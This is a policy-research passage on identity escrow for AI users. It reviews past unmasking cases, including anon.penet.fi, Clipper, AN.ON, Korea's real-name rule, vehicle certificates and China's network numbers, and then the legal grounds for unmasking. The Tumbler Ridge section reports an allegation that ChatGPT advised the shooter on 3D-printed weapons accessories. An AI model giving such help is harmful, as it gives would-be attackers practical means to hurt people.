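*The Church of Scientology vs. anon.penet.fi* (Newman, 1996) describes what happened to that user. Helsingius gave the police an email address at the California Institute of Technology, and private investigators working for the Church visited the university the same day. The university refused to tell the investigators whose address it was. It told the Los Angeles police, who promised not to pass the name on, but the Church seems to have contacted the user shortly afterwards.

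The user had two layers of protection, like someone in Kilian and Petrank's design whose registration number can't identify them without the issuer's records. The university rightly turned away the private investigators, but it could not control the name once the police had it.

In 1996 the police asked Helsingius to identify two more users, this time over an alleged breach of the Church's copyright. He argued that Finland's constitution protected confidential messages in the investigation of such a minor offence. The Helsinki District Court ruled against him on 22 August because a witness cannot withhold information and the law did not protect messages sent to a public group. He shut the service eight days later. It had over half a million users according to *Johan Helsingius closes his Internet remailer* (1996), or almost 700,000 users and about 10,000 messages a day according to Ius Mentis'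 *Pseudonymous servers*. An appeal court suspended the order in September, but Helsingius did not plan to reopen until Finnish law was clearer.

Meanwhile the authorities of an Asian country wanted to know who had posted negative statements about a former government minister.

None of these demands involved a murder or a terrorist plot, and a trace party for AI should expect similar demands. A publisher might want the name of a customer who got a model to reproduce its novels, and a politician might want to know who had used one to write a satire. Helsingius resisted, but a single court could compel him because he held the whole list. If reading the list had required a second key holder in another country, the Helsinki court could not have got the addresses from him alone.

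### Two agents for the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993, used escrow to make the content of phone calls recoverable, rather than callers' identities. The chip encrypted each call and sent an encrypted copy of the call's key with it. Police who had tapped the line could recover that key with the chip's own 80-bit key, which the government split between two escrow agents.

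The division used exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With a four-bit key, one agent might hold 0110 and the other 1100, which combine to give the key 1010. An agent with only one string learns nothing about the key, because the other string could be any four bits.

The two escrow agents were the standards agency NIST and a division of the Treasury, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994). To get a key, investigators had to send both agents a written request that gave the chip's serial number and certified that the wiretap was lawful. A lawyer on the case also had to vouch for the wiretap.

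*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes controls against rogue employees. Officers from both escrow agents watched the programming of every batch of chips, and nobody needed to see a whole key. When a wiretap ended, investigators had to delete the key and send each agent a confirmation. But both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal investigators who would use the keys, and the agents were only required to check assurances rather than evidence.

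In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could make the chips accept a useless copy of the key, because the checksum protecting it was only 16 bits long. Denning and Smid replied that this took about 42 minutes on average, too long for a phone call, and that later devices could lock after repeated failures. NIST (1994) said that government researchers had known and accepted that users could defeat the feature with enough time and trouble.

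A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a cheater can try them all. An escrow system for AI that used verifiable encryption would not have this particular weakness.

Clipper had bigger problems than its checksum. Almost all of the 298 comments from industry and individuals opposed it, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). Some commenters thought criminals were unlikely to use it. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze recalls that AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, a phone device costing over $1,000. He thinks the scheme would have failed even with a stronger checksum, because the key database was an attractive target and software was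 making encryption nearly free.

By the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed its export rules for encryption. Strong encryption then spread, but police encountered it in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that investigators could usually find the unencrypted text, or the keys, on someone's computer.

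Clipper is weak evidence about how well two escrow agents protect people, because as of September 1994 the agents had not released any keys for a real investigation. It is better evidence that people avoid escrow when they can get the same service without it. Frontier developers have more leverage than the makers of Clipper phones because they can refuse any request that lacks a valid escrow proof, but they keep that leverage only while their models are clearly better than the ones people can use without escrow.

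### A court order for AN.ON

AN.ON was a German service for anonymous web browsing that had no party assigned to trace users until a court order created one. It mixed users' traffic together through a chain of servers and kept no records of which sites each user visited. Its operators included the Technical University of Dresden and the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

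In June 2003, police investigating child abuse images asked the AN.ON project to identify a user. It had no data to give them, so the federal police asked it to record future visits to a particular internet forum. According to *Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"* (Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski, 2003), the project replied that this required an order under Germany's interception law. A court instead issued an order under a different law, which had a lower threshold and covered only records that a provider already kept.

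The order's wording was also far too broad. It named an internet address that AN.ON's users shared, so a literal reading would have covered all of them. Only the police's cover letter specified the forum. The project appealed, but the appeal did not suspend the order. The project's programmers therefore changed the last server in the chain to log each forum visitor's address, with the date and time.

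The project did not tell its users about the new function, because it believed it could not disclose an ongoing investigation. People found it by reading the project's published source code. Bäumler and colleagues call the silence a mistake. EDRi, a European digital rights group, reported that the developers felt free to explain themselves only after a public outcry.

The function recorded one visit. By the project's account, a higher court had suspended the order on 11 July, but a "technical mistake" delayed the notice until 26 August. The visit took place between those dates. The project switched the function off and refused to hand over the record. Four days later, on a Saturday, police went to the institute director's home with a search-and-seizure order. The project gave them the record to prevent a search of the university.

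On 15 September the court ruled that the original order had no legal basis, as EDRi's *Legal victory for German anonymiser AN.ON* reports. By then the police had held the record for two weeks.

An escrow system could guard against this sequence by having the key holders wait for any appeal to end, unless someone is in immediate danger. A bad order would also expose more in an escrow system, because a trace party can open any request still in the developer's logs. AN.ON could log only future visits, so people who had used the forum earlier stayed anonymous.

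Users could discover the change by reading AN.ON's published code. Under ordinary escrow, published code would not reveal that an identity had been unmasked, because opening a stored ciphertext requires no new software on the developer's servers. Users would need a public record of each opening to find out.

### South Korea's real-name rule

In July 2007, South Korea began requiring its largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted on them. By 2009, the rule covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Users typically proved who they were with their name and resident registration number, a 13-digit number that includes the holder's date of birth. They could then post under a nickname that hid their name from other readers, but not from the website. The website had to keep the information needed to identify them until six months after a post came down.

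The government hoped that people would behave better if the authorities could trace them. Abusive comments fell only slightly, from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to the Korea Communications Commission. Daegon Cho and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a larger effect, with swearing and similar behaviour falling by up to 30% in some groups. The change came mainly from people who posted only once or twice, while the most frequent commenters barely changed.

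Korean users also had alternatives abroad. Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube in 2009 to avoid checking identities, but users could still upload and comment by choosing another country in their settings.

The authorities still pursued the wrong person under the rule. In January 2009 prosecutors traced a blogger known as Minerva, whose gloomy economic forecasts had attracted a large following, and arrested him for spreading false information. A court acquitted him in April, after he had spent more than three months in custody.

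In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. Korean websites had collected registration numbers before 2007, so the rule was not the only reason they held this data, but it gave large sites a legal reason to keep identifying people. At the time, victims could rarely get a new registration number.

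The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim but found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly. The authorities could already trace offenders through their IP addresses, and victims could have posts removed or sue for damages. The rule discouraged lawful speech, excluded people without a registration number, such as many foreigners, and put Korean sites at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The court also objected that storing everyone's details exposed them to leaks and treated the whole population as potential criminals for investigators' convenience.

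Escrow would have answered only some of these objections. With an escrow credential, Nate would have held nicknames and ciphertexts instead of registration numbers, and the hackers would have learned much less. But every poster would still have had to enrol, and people afraid of the state would still have known that someone could identify them.

The Korean figures also suggest that developers should not expect escrow to deter much everyday misuse. They are weaker evidence about planned crimes, because someone preparing an attack on a hospital will probably think about being traced, while someone who insults a footballer in anger may not.

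### Rotating certificates for cars

Cars that warn each other of danger, like anonymous customers, need to prove they are legitimate without being tracked. Each car broadcasts its position and speed about ten times a second, and signs each message so that other cars know it comes from a genuine vehicle. If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with roadside receivers could follow it around a city. The main US design, the Security Credential Management System, therefore gives each car 20 short-lived pseudonymous certificates a week and has it switch between them every few minutes.

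A car needs 1,040 certificates a year and can store 3,120, enough for three years. For 300 million vehicles, the system would have to issue about 312 billion a year. A car that is driven for ten hours in a week and switches certificates every five minutes will still use each one about six times that week.

If a faulty or hacked car sends false warnings, other cars need to reject all its certificates, including those it has not yet used. Two organisations called linkage authorities make this possible:

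1. Each authority picks a secret seed for the car and hashes it every week to get the next week's seed.
2. From each weekly seed, it calculates one value for each of that week's 20 certificates, and encrypts the values so that only the certificate issuer can read them.
3. The issuer combines the two authorities' values by exclusive-or and puts the result in the certificate. With four-bit values, 0110 and 1011 would give 1101.
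4. To revoke the car, the two authorities release their current seeds, and the system publishes them in a list that it sends to all vehicles.

Other cars can then calculate the values in the revoked car's present and future certificates, and ignore its messages. As with Nymble's tickets, they cannot calculate the values from earlier weeks, so the driver's trips in those weeks stay unlinked. By contrast, the trapdoor in the original traceable signatures exposes all of a suspect's past signatures too.

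Neither linkage authority can follow a car on its own. The organisation that receives a car's requests for certificates knows which device sent them but cannot see the certificates, while the issuer sees the certificates but not which device they are for. None of them needs the owner's name to revoke a car's certificates. An AI developer could use the same design to cut off an offender's future pseudonyms, but police would need another way to find out who held the credential.

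As with prompts, the main weakness is that the messages themselves can link one pseudonym to the next. If a car changes its certificate while driving along an empty road at 90 km/h, anyone receiving its messages can easily tell it is the same car. In simulations published in 2010, Wiedersheim and colleagues found that an observer who received every message could usually follow vehicles through their changes of pseudonym.

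European rules make different choices:

| | US design | European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates valid at the same time | 20 | Up to 100 |
| Supply loaded in advance | Up to three years | Up to three months |
| Response to a misbehaving car | Publish its seeds, so that others reject its certificates | Refuse it new certificates |

The European approach needs no linkage authorities, but a hacked car could keep sending valid messages for up to three months.

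Neither version has been tested at full scale. The US government proposed in January 2017 to make the technology compulsory in new cars, then withdrew the proposal in 2023. Pilot projects ran in New York, Tampa and Wyoming. In Europe the technology is voluntary, and Volkswagen began fitting it as standard with the eighth-generation Golf. The design is good evidence that engineers can build a system that bans a participant without identifying them, but these deployments provide little evidence of how the authorities would behave under pressure.

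### China's network numbers

China's national network identity service hides people's names from companies but not from the state. Its rules took effect on 15 July 2025. A user proves their identity through a government app and receives a "network number", a string of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details. They can give websites this number instead of their name and identity card number. Chinese law already required many online services to check users' real names, so the service mainly changes who holds those names.

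Officials present it as a privacy measure. Companies had used real-name rules to justify collecting more personal data than they needed, and much of it leaked. A platform that accepts a network number may not also demand the user's plain identity details, unless the law requires them or the user agrees. The service is voluntary, and state media reported about 6 million registered users in May 2025, well under 1% of the country's internet users.

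The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, both checks identities and acts as the trace party, so it can match a number to a person without any outside body's help. Kilian and Petrank wanted the trace party to do nothing until someone brought it a case, but this service confirms identities as people sign up to websites, so it can also learn which websites they use.

Critics objected as soon as the government published a draft in 2024. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the plan to the health codes that controlled people's movements during the pandemic, and warned that it could let the state monitor everything a person did online. Her post disappeared and the social network Weibo suspended her account. Xiao Qiang, who studies internet censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that the authorities could use a single identity system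 to shut a person out of the internet.

Others feared that a central database would attract hackers. In 2022, someone had offered to sell records on about a billion people, saying the data came from the Shanghai police.

A network number would keep an AI developer from learning Alice's name and spare her from uploading her identity card to every service. This would be a real improvement if she mainly feared a company's data breach. But the police would still have the power to identify her, even if she were a journalist asking a model to help her investigate them. China's separate system for AI agents divides that power between two state bodies, which would add a step but would not involve an independent judge.

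### The case in "Keys Under Doormats"

By 2015, officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere had repeatedly called for access to encrypted data. That July, 15 security specialists, including Blaze, published *Keys under doormats*, a report opposing the idea. According to Conner-Simons (2015), their central question was whether such access was technically possible without making users less secure. CircleID (2015) lists the report's three main objections: government access would reverse good security practices, make systems more complex and create concentrated targets for attackers. In the report, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues also ask how anyone could govern a worldwide access system in a way that respects human rights.

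Kilian and Petrank had answered part of this case in 1998. They argued that escrowing messages is usually coercive, because the authorities must be able to obtain any two people's conversation without either person's request or consent. Both people lose by taking part, so both have reason to bypass the system. With identity escrow, the service wants the identity to be recoverable and has to ask the trace party to recover it. The user may also gain, if the alternative is to give a name at the start.

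Identity escrow for AI also differs because a developer can normally read its customers' prompts already, so escrowing their names does not require weakening any encryption that hides prompts from the developer.

But the distinction between identity and content matters less after an unmasking, because investigators who ask who sent a request already have its text. Learning who wrote a known message can do as much harm as reading a known person's messages, as the case of the anon.penet.fi user shows.

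The objection about security practices also applies to identity escrow, but less strongly. Modern messaging apps delete encryption keys soon after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Government access would require someone to keep the means of reading them. Identity escrow does not change the connection's encryption, but it depends on a long-lived trace key that can open every identity in the logs. The key holders could limit the damage from a theft by creating a new key each month and destroying each one after a year, though this would hinder late investigations as much as deleting old signatures would.

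The complexity of earlier escrow systems is almost as much of a problem for escrowed identity. An ordinary account needs a password and a database. Escrow adds credentials, proofs, a separate identity checker, several key holders and a way to remove banned users. A mistake in any of these could expose people or let attackers in.

Escrow systems also give attackers a concentrated target. Preneel's *The ongoing crypto wars* cites cases in which attackers exploited access systems. In Greece, intruders used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's network to listen to about 100 people in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into telephone companies, including systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. A thief would need both the developer's logs and the trace key, but a foreign intelligence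 service might think it worthwhile to steal both to learn the names behind millions of private conversations.

Preneel's slides also repeat the objection that escrow will not catch clever criminals and spies. The objection applies to AI too, because these people can steal credentials or run an open-weight model.

The governance objection may be the hardest to answer, because a developer with customers in 100 countries could receive demands from all of their governments. Helsingius dealt with requests from two continents while running his service in his free time.

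Kilian and Petrank conceded that adding an escrow agent almost inevitably makes a system less secure. They claimed that escrow can still improve privacy, but whether it does depends on what it replaces. A penetration tester who now sends Anthropic a passport scan would reveal less to the company with an escrow credential. But a student who now uses a chatbot with a throwaway email address would have to give her name to an identity checker for the first time, as Korean commenters did in 2007.

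## Legal grounds for unmasking and for relying on another party's identity check

A trace party can promise to unmask customers only in serious cases, but a court may order it to do so in others. Lawmakers wrote the relevant rules for telephone companies, email providers and websites, not for an organisation that holds only a key. A developer that never learns its customers' names must also deal with rules for banks and exporters, under which firms are usually expected to know their customers.

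### What American police can demand

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what police need before a communications provider gives them a customer's data.

| Information | What police normally need | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, connection times | Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, usually with no judge involved |
| Other records about the customer | Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material |
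| Content, such as prompts and answers | Search warrant | Probable cause |
| Any of these in an emergency | Nothing, but the provider may refuse | The provider's good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury |

The act would let police get some older messages without a warrant, but a federal appeals court ruled this unconstitutional in 2010, and large providers now insist on a warrant for all content.

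Congress wrote the act for email and rented storage, and it is unclear whether it covers conversations with a model. OpenAI (2026) still follows much the same scheme. It requires American authorities to present at least a subpoena to get a user's name and a warrant to get conversations. It will also preserve data for 90 days, renewable once, while police obtain the required legal documents.

This scheme suits cases where police know the suspect and want to read the messages. With escrow, investigators already have the prompt used in the hospital attack and need only the name, which is the information American law protects least. But in *R v Spencer* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court held that police generally need a court's authorisation before an internet provider tells them which customer was using an IP address, because the name reveals what a particular person did anonymously online. By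 that reasoning, police should need a warrant to unmask Alice.

A trace party might not even have the act's protection, since it neither carries nor stores anyone's messages. The surest defence against a disclosure order is to be unable to comply. The news site CyberInsider reports that Proton VPN, a Swiss service that hides users' internet addresses, has received 458 binding orders since 2017 and disclosed no user information, because it keeps no logs that would identify anyone. A trace party cannot use this defence, because it must be able to identify people.

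Governments still make few demands of AI developers, but the number is growing. The table combines the latest half-year totals in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* with earlier reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. Numbers in brackets are requests that led to disclosure.

| Company and period | Names and other non-content data | Content | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
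| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

These figures exclude US national security demands, which companies may report only in ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 of them in the second half of 2025.

If all OpenAI's customers had used escrow, the trace party would have received about three requests for names a day in the first half of 2026, which a small staff could examine properly. But in the same six months OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, or about 700 a day. American law requires online providers to report such material when they find it, but lets them decide whether to include the user's identity. A developer could therefore attach the encrypted identity to each report, and the trace party could decrypt it only if police chose to pursue the case.

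### Lawsuits against anonymous people

Private litigants also seek users' names. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas for user data and, where legally possible and appropriate, tells users before disclosing anything. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving private litigants the content of messages, but it does not bar them from disclosing customers' names.

American courts have developed their own tests for unmasking people in civil cases. The best known comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2001. Dendrite, a software company, wanted the name of someone who had criticised its accounting on a Yahoo message board. The court held that a plaintiff in this position must:

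1. try to notify the anonymous speaker, for example on the same message board, and allow time for an objection;
2. identify the exact statements at issue;
3. produce enough evidence to support every element of the claim.

The judge then weighs the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need to identify the speaker. Dendrite lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a similar test in 2005 but left out this last step, and some courts ask for less evidence.

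A court might decide that these tests do not cover prompts, because a prompt is not a public statement. *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton*, a Colorado case from 2002, may be a closer precedent. Police had found a drug laboratory and two manuals on making drugs in a home, and an empty envelope from a Denver bookshop in the rubbish, and they wanted the shop's record of what it had sent. The state's Supreme Court refused, holding that police must show a compelling need for a particular record of someone's reading, and that the bookseller must have a hearing first. A request to identify a user who asked a model about a poison raises much the same issue.

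Escrow makes it harder to notify the user, because nobody knows whom to contact. The trace party could post a notice tied to the request on a public bulletin board. Alice's software would check the board, as it does for penalties in zk-promises. She could then oppose the order through a lawyer without giving the court her name.

### Requests from other countries

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The act also allows agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies, and Britain and Australia have them. Other countries often have to make requests under mutual legal assistance treaties, which can take months. OpenAI accepts some foreign orders directly if they would bind a company in the requesting country and are consistent with US law and international human rights norms.

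Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a service provider in another to produce electronic evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can issue the order without a judge if its only purpose is to identify a user. It is unclear whether a trace party would count as a service provider.

European law also limits what a key holder in Europe can do for a foreign court. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an American order to transfer personal data is not enforceable in itself unless it rests on an international agreement such as a treaty. If holders in the United States, Ireland and Switzerland share a key that any two of them can use, American investigators might wait months for the second holder. That delay could be acceptable for an attack last year, but not for a shooting that someone seems to be planning.

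### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). Software had flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to report it. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for reporting. The shooter had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

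OpenAI began revising its criteria some months before the letter. The criteria now recognize that a user can pose an imminent risk without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account if it discovered that account today. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is close to the old threshold, so most of the change is in what reviewers accept as evidence of such a risk.

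*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further allegation, made in a November media report, that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories in the months before the attack. If this is true, some of the most alarming conversations may have been on the second account, since OpenAI had closed the first in June.

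Canadian privacy law allowed OpenAI to warn the police in an emergency but did not require it to. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot services crisis-intervention duties (DLA Piper, 2026). A new commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the federal police (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*). Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported in September that British Columbia also wanted the criminal law changed to hold AI accountable. The federal bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026), so it had not yet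 created any duty to report.

Escrow would not have affected the original warning, because OpenAI's software and staff could still have read the conversations. It also would not have corrected the decision not to report them. A trace party can stop a mistaken referral, but it sees only the cases a developer brings, so it cannot notice a missing one. An outside panel could reduce this problem by reading a sample of conversations that led to a ban but not a referral, without seeing any names.

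Escrow might have mattered most for the second account. If each person could have only one credential, banning it would have kept the shooter out of ChatGPT, except through someone else's credential or a service that didn't require one. With escrow, however, OpenAI could not have searched for accounts under the suspect's name after the shooting. The trace party would have had to release a trapdoor for finding that person's requests.

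### Drafting an unmasking rule

A rule for AI has to cover both crimes that have already happened and threats like the one in Tumbler Ridge. These are strict and loose versions of its main elements:

| Element | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | A short list: killing or serious injury, attacks on essential services, mass-casualty weapons, child sexual abuse | Any crime, or a serious breach of the developer's terms |
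| Level of suspicion | Probable cause, with evidence from outside the conversation | Reasonable suspicion based on the conversation alone |
| Who applies | Police or prosecutors | Developers and private litigants too |
| Who decides | A judge, then at least two key holders | One official at the trace party |
| Urgency | A faster route only when a life is in danger | A faster route whenever police ask for one |
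| Notice to the user | Before unmasking, unless a judge allows a delay of up to a year | Only if prosecutors bring charges |
| Appeal | Suspends the unmasking | Possible only afterwards |
| Deletion | Encrypted identities after a year, wrongly revealed names immediately | When the developer deletes its logs |
| Public statistics | Requests, refusals, unmaskings and known mistakes, by offence and country | One annual total |

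Supporters of a strict rule can point to how often developers make mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, more than one for every ten appeals. Many wrongly banned users may never have appealed. Unlike a ban, an unmasking cannot be reversed. A short list of offences would also give the trace party a clear reason to refuse copyright complaints like the one Johan Helsingius faced in Finland.

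The best argument for a loose rule is that someone planning an attack may leave no outside evidence until it is too late. A rule that requires a stolen file or a matching piece of malware would not help investigators prevent a shooting. A rule too strict to be useful could also push developers and legislators back to requiring real names, the all-or-nothing approach that Kilian and Petrank wanted to avoid.

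The strict version seems right for past crimes, but threats to life call for a looser procedure. The developer could then apply directly, and the conversation alone could be enough. Two on-call key holders would decide within hours and give the name only to the police. A judge would review the decision within two days. If the judge disagreed, the police would have to delete the name, and the trace party would tell the user what had happened. Key holders should still question claims of urgency. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of the ten emergency cases in late 2025, though it did not explain the refusals in its report.

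The time limit for deletion also has to match how long the developer keeps prompts. Once a prompt is deleted, an encrypted identity is of little use as evidence, because nobody can show what the user signed. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

If the developer and the key holders adopt the rule only by contract, it will limit what they do voluntarily but not what a court can order. A law could require a judge's approval and confine unmasking to the listed offences. Without such a law, customers would depend on courts to apply tests like *Dendrite*, and on key holders in other countries to resist improper orders.

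### Relying on someone else's identity check

Banks already rely on each other's identity checks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, allows this in its Recommendation 17 under several conditions. The bank must:

- immediately obtain the necessary information about who the customer is, who ultimately owns a corporate customer, and what the customer wants the account for;
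- make sure that the other firm will provide copies of the identity documents without delay on request;
- satisfy itself that the other firm is subject to supervision and has proper procedures for checking customers and keeping records;
- consider the risks of the country where the other firm is based.

The bank remains responsible if the check is wrong.

An escrow credential would not meet this standard because the bank has to receive the customer's identity, not just an assurance that someone has checked it. Hiring the identity checker as a contractor would not help, since the contractor would then act for the bank and under its control. FATF also expects firms to keep identity records for at least five years after a customer leaves. A similar rule for AI would prevent the identity checker from deleting Alice's passport scan after issuing her credential, so a hacker could still steal it.

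FATF's standards do not cover AI developers as such, so lawmakers could write a different rule for them. The cloud rule the US government proposed in 2024 would have required providers to collect names, but a law for AI could accept a proof of the relevant fact instead. A regulator would supervise the identity checker, which would keep the documents and give them to the authorities when the law required it. The developer would still be responsible for choosing a competent checker and refusing customers whose proofs had expired.

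### Sanctions and export controls

US sanctions law generally does not prescribe how companies check identities, but it can penalise them for serving a sanctioned person even by accident. A recent proof that Alice is not on the sanctions list would help a developer show that it had taken care, which can reduce a penalty. The proof would not be a complete defence if the identity checker had confused her with someone else.

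The developer may also have to freeze property. Suppose the US government sanctions Bob while he holds $500 in prepaid credit. The developer would normally have to block the money and report it within ten business days. The developer could reject his next sanctions proof, but if he had bought blind-signed tokens, it could not tell which ones were his. The identity checker would have to identify him, and the company that sold the tokens would have to report the balance. The law would need to assign these duties clearly.

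In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The government does not publish such letters, and its use of one to cover foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Under the letter, API access to a model also counted as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had taken the opposite position on cloud software in three published opinions, and that an Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

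Under rules like these, a credential would have to show more than citizenship. US export regulations normally treat permanent residents and refugees like citizens, so a credential might need to prove that its holder is legally a "US person". On 26 June the department exempted the foreign employees of certain trusted partners, and applying that exemption would have required proof of employment as well. An identity checker cannot predict every such category when it examines a passport.

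For business customers, ownership may be the important fact. A US rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence in some cases where a data centre provides significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule does not cover ordinary requests to a model, but a similar rule could. An identity checker could examine a company's ownership and sign a statement that its parent was not in a listed country.

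The developer still could not ignore other evidence. The new rule depends on what an exporter knows, and US export regulations count deliberately avoiding the facts as "knowledge". If a customer's prompts repeatedly mentioned its parent company in Beijing, the developer would have to ask questions even if the customer had a valid ownership proof. A separate rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms requires exporters to resolve such doubts themselves or get a licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*, but the Commerce Department has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

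### Does a developer without the key hold personal data?

The GDPR applies to information about any identified or identifiable person. It describes data as pseudonymised if nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, and that information is kept separately and securely. Alice's escrowed requests fit this description because the trace party and the identity checker hold the additional information.

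The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the writers' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the list matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

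The court held that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it. But pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient like Deloitte only if the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the writers. The SRB itself could identify them, so it had to name the recipients when it collected the comments, even if the data was not personal data for Deloitte.

An earlier case suggests that a developer is not in Deloitte's position, though a developer might argue that it is. In 2016 the court ruled on a complaint by Patrick Breyer, a German politician, about websites that recorded visitors' changing IP addresses. Only the visitors' internet providers knew whose addresses they were. The court held that the addresses could still be personal data for the website's operator if, after a cyberattack, the operator could legally ask the authorities to get the visitor's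 name from the provider. Identity escrow deliberately creates almost exactly this route to a user's name.

Many prompts identify their writers or name other people, which is another reason to treat the logs as personal data. A court could decide that a single short request is anonymous in the developer's hands once its ciphertext has been deleted. It is much less likely to decide this about millions of prompts whose writers the developer can identify with the trace party's help.

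Pseudonyms still make compliance easier. The GDPR recognises them as a security measure, and a developer does not have to collect names just to answer people's requests for their data. To get a copy of her API requests, Alice would have to show which ones were hers. Traceable signatures would let her prove that she signed them without giving the developer her name.
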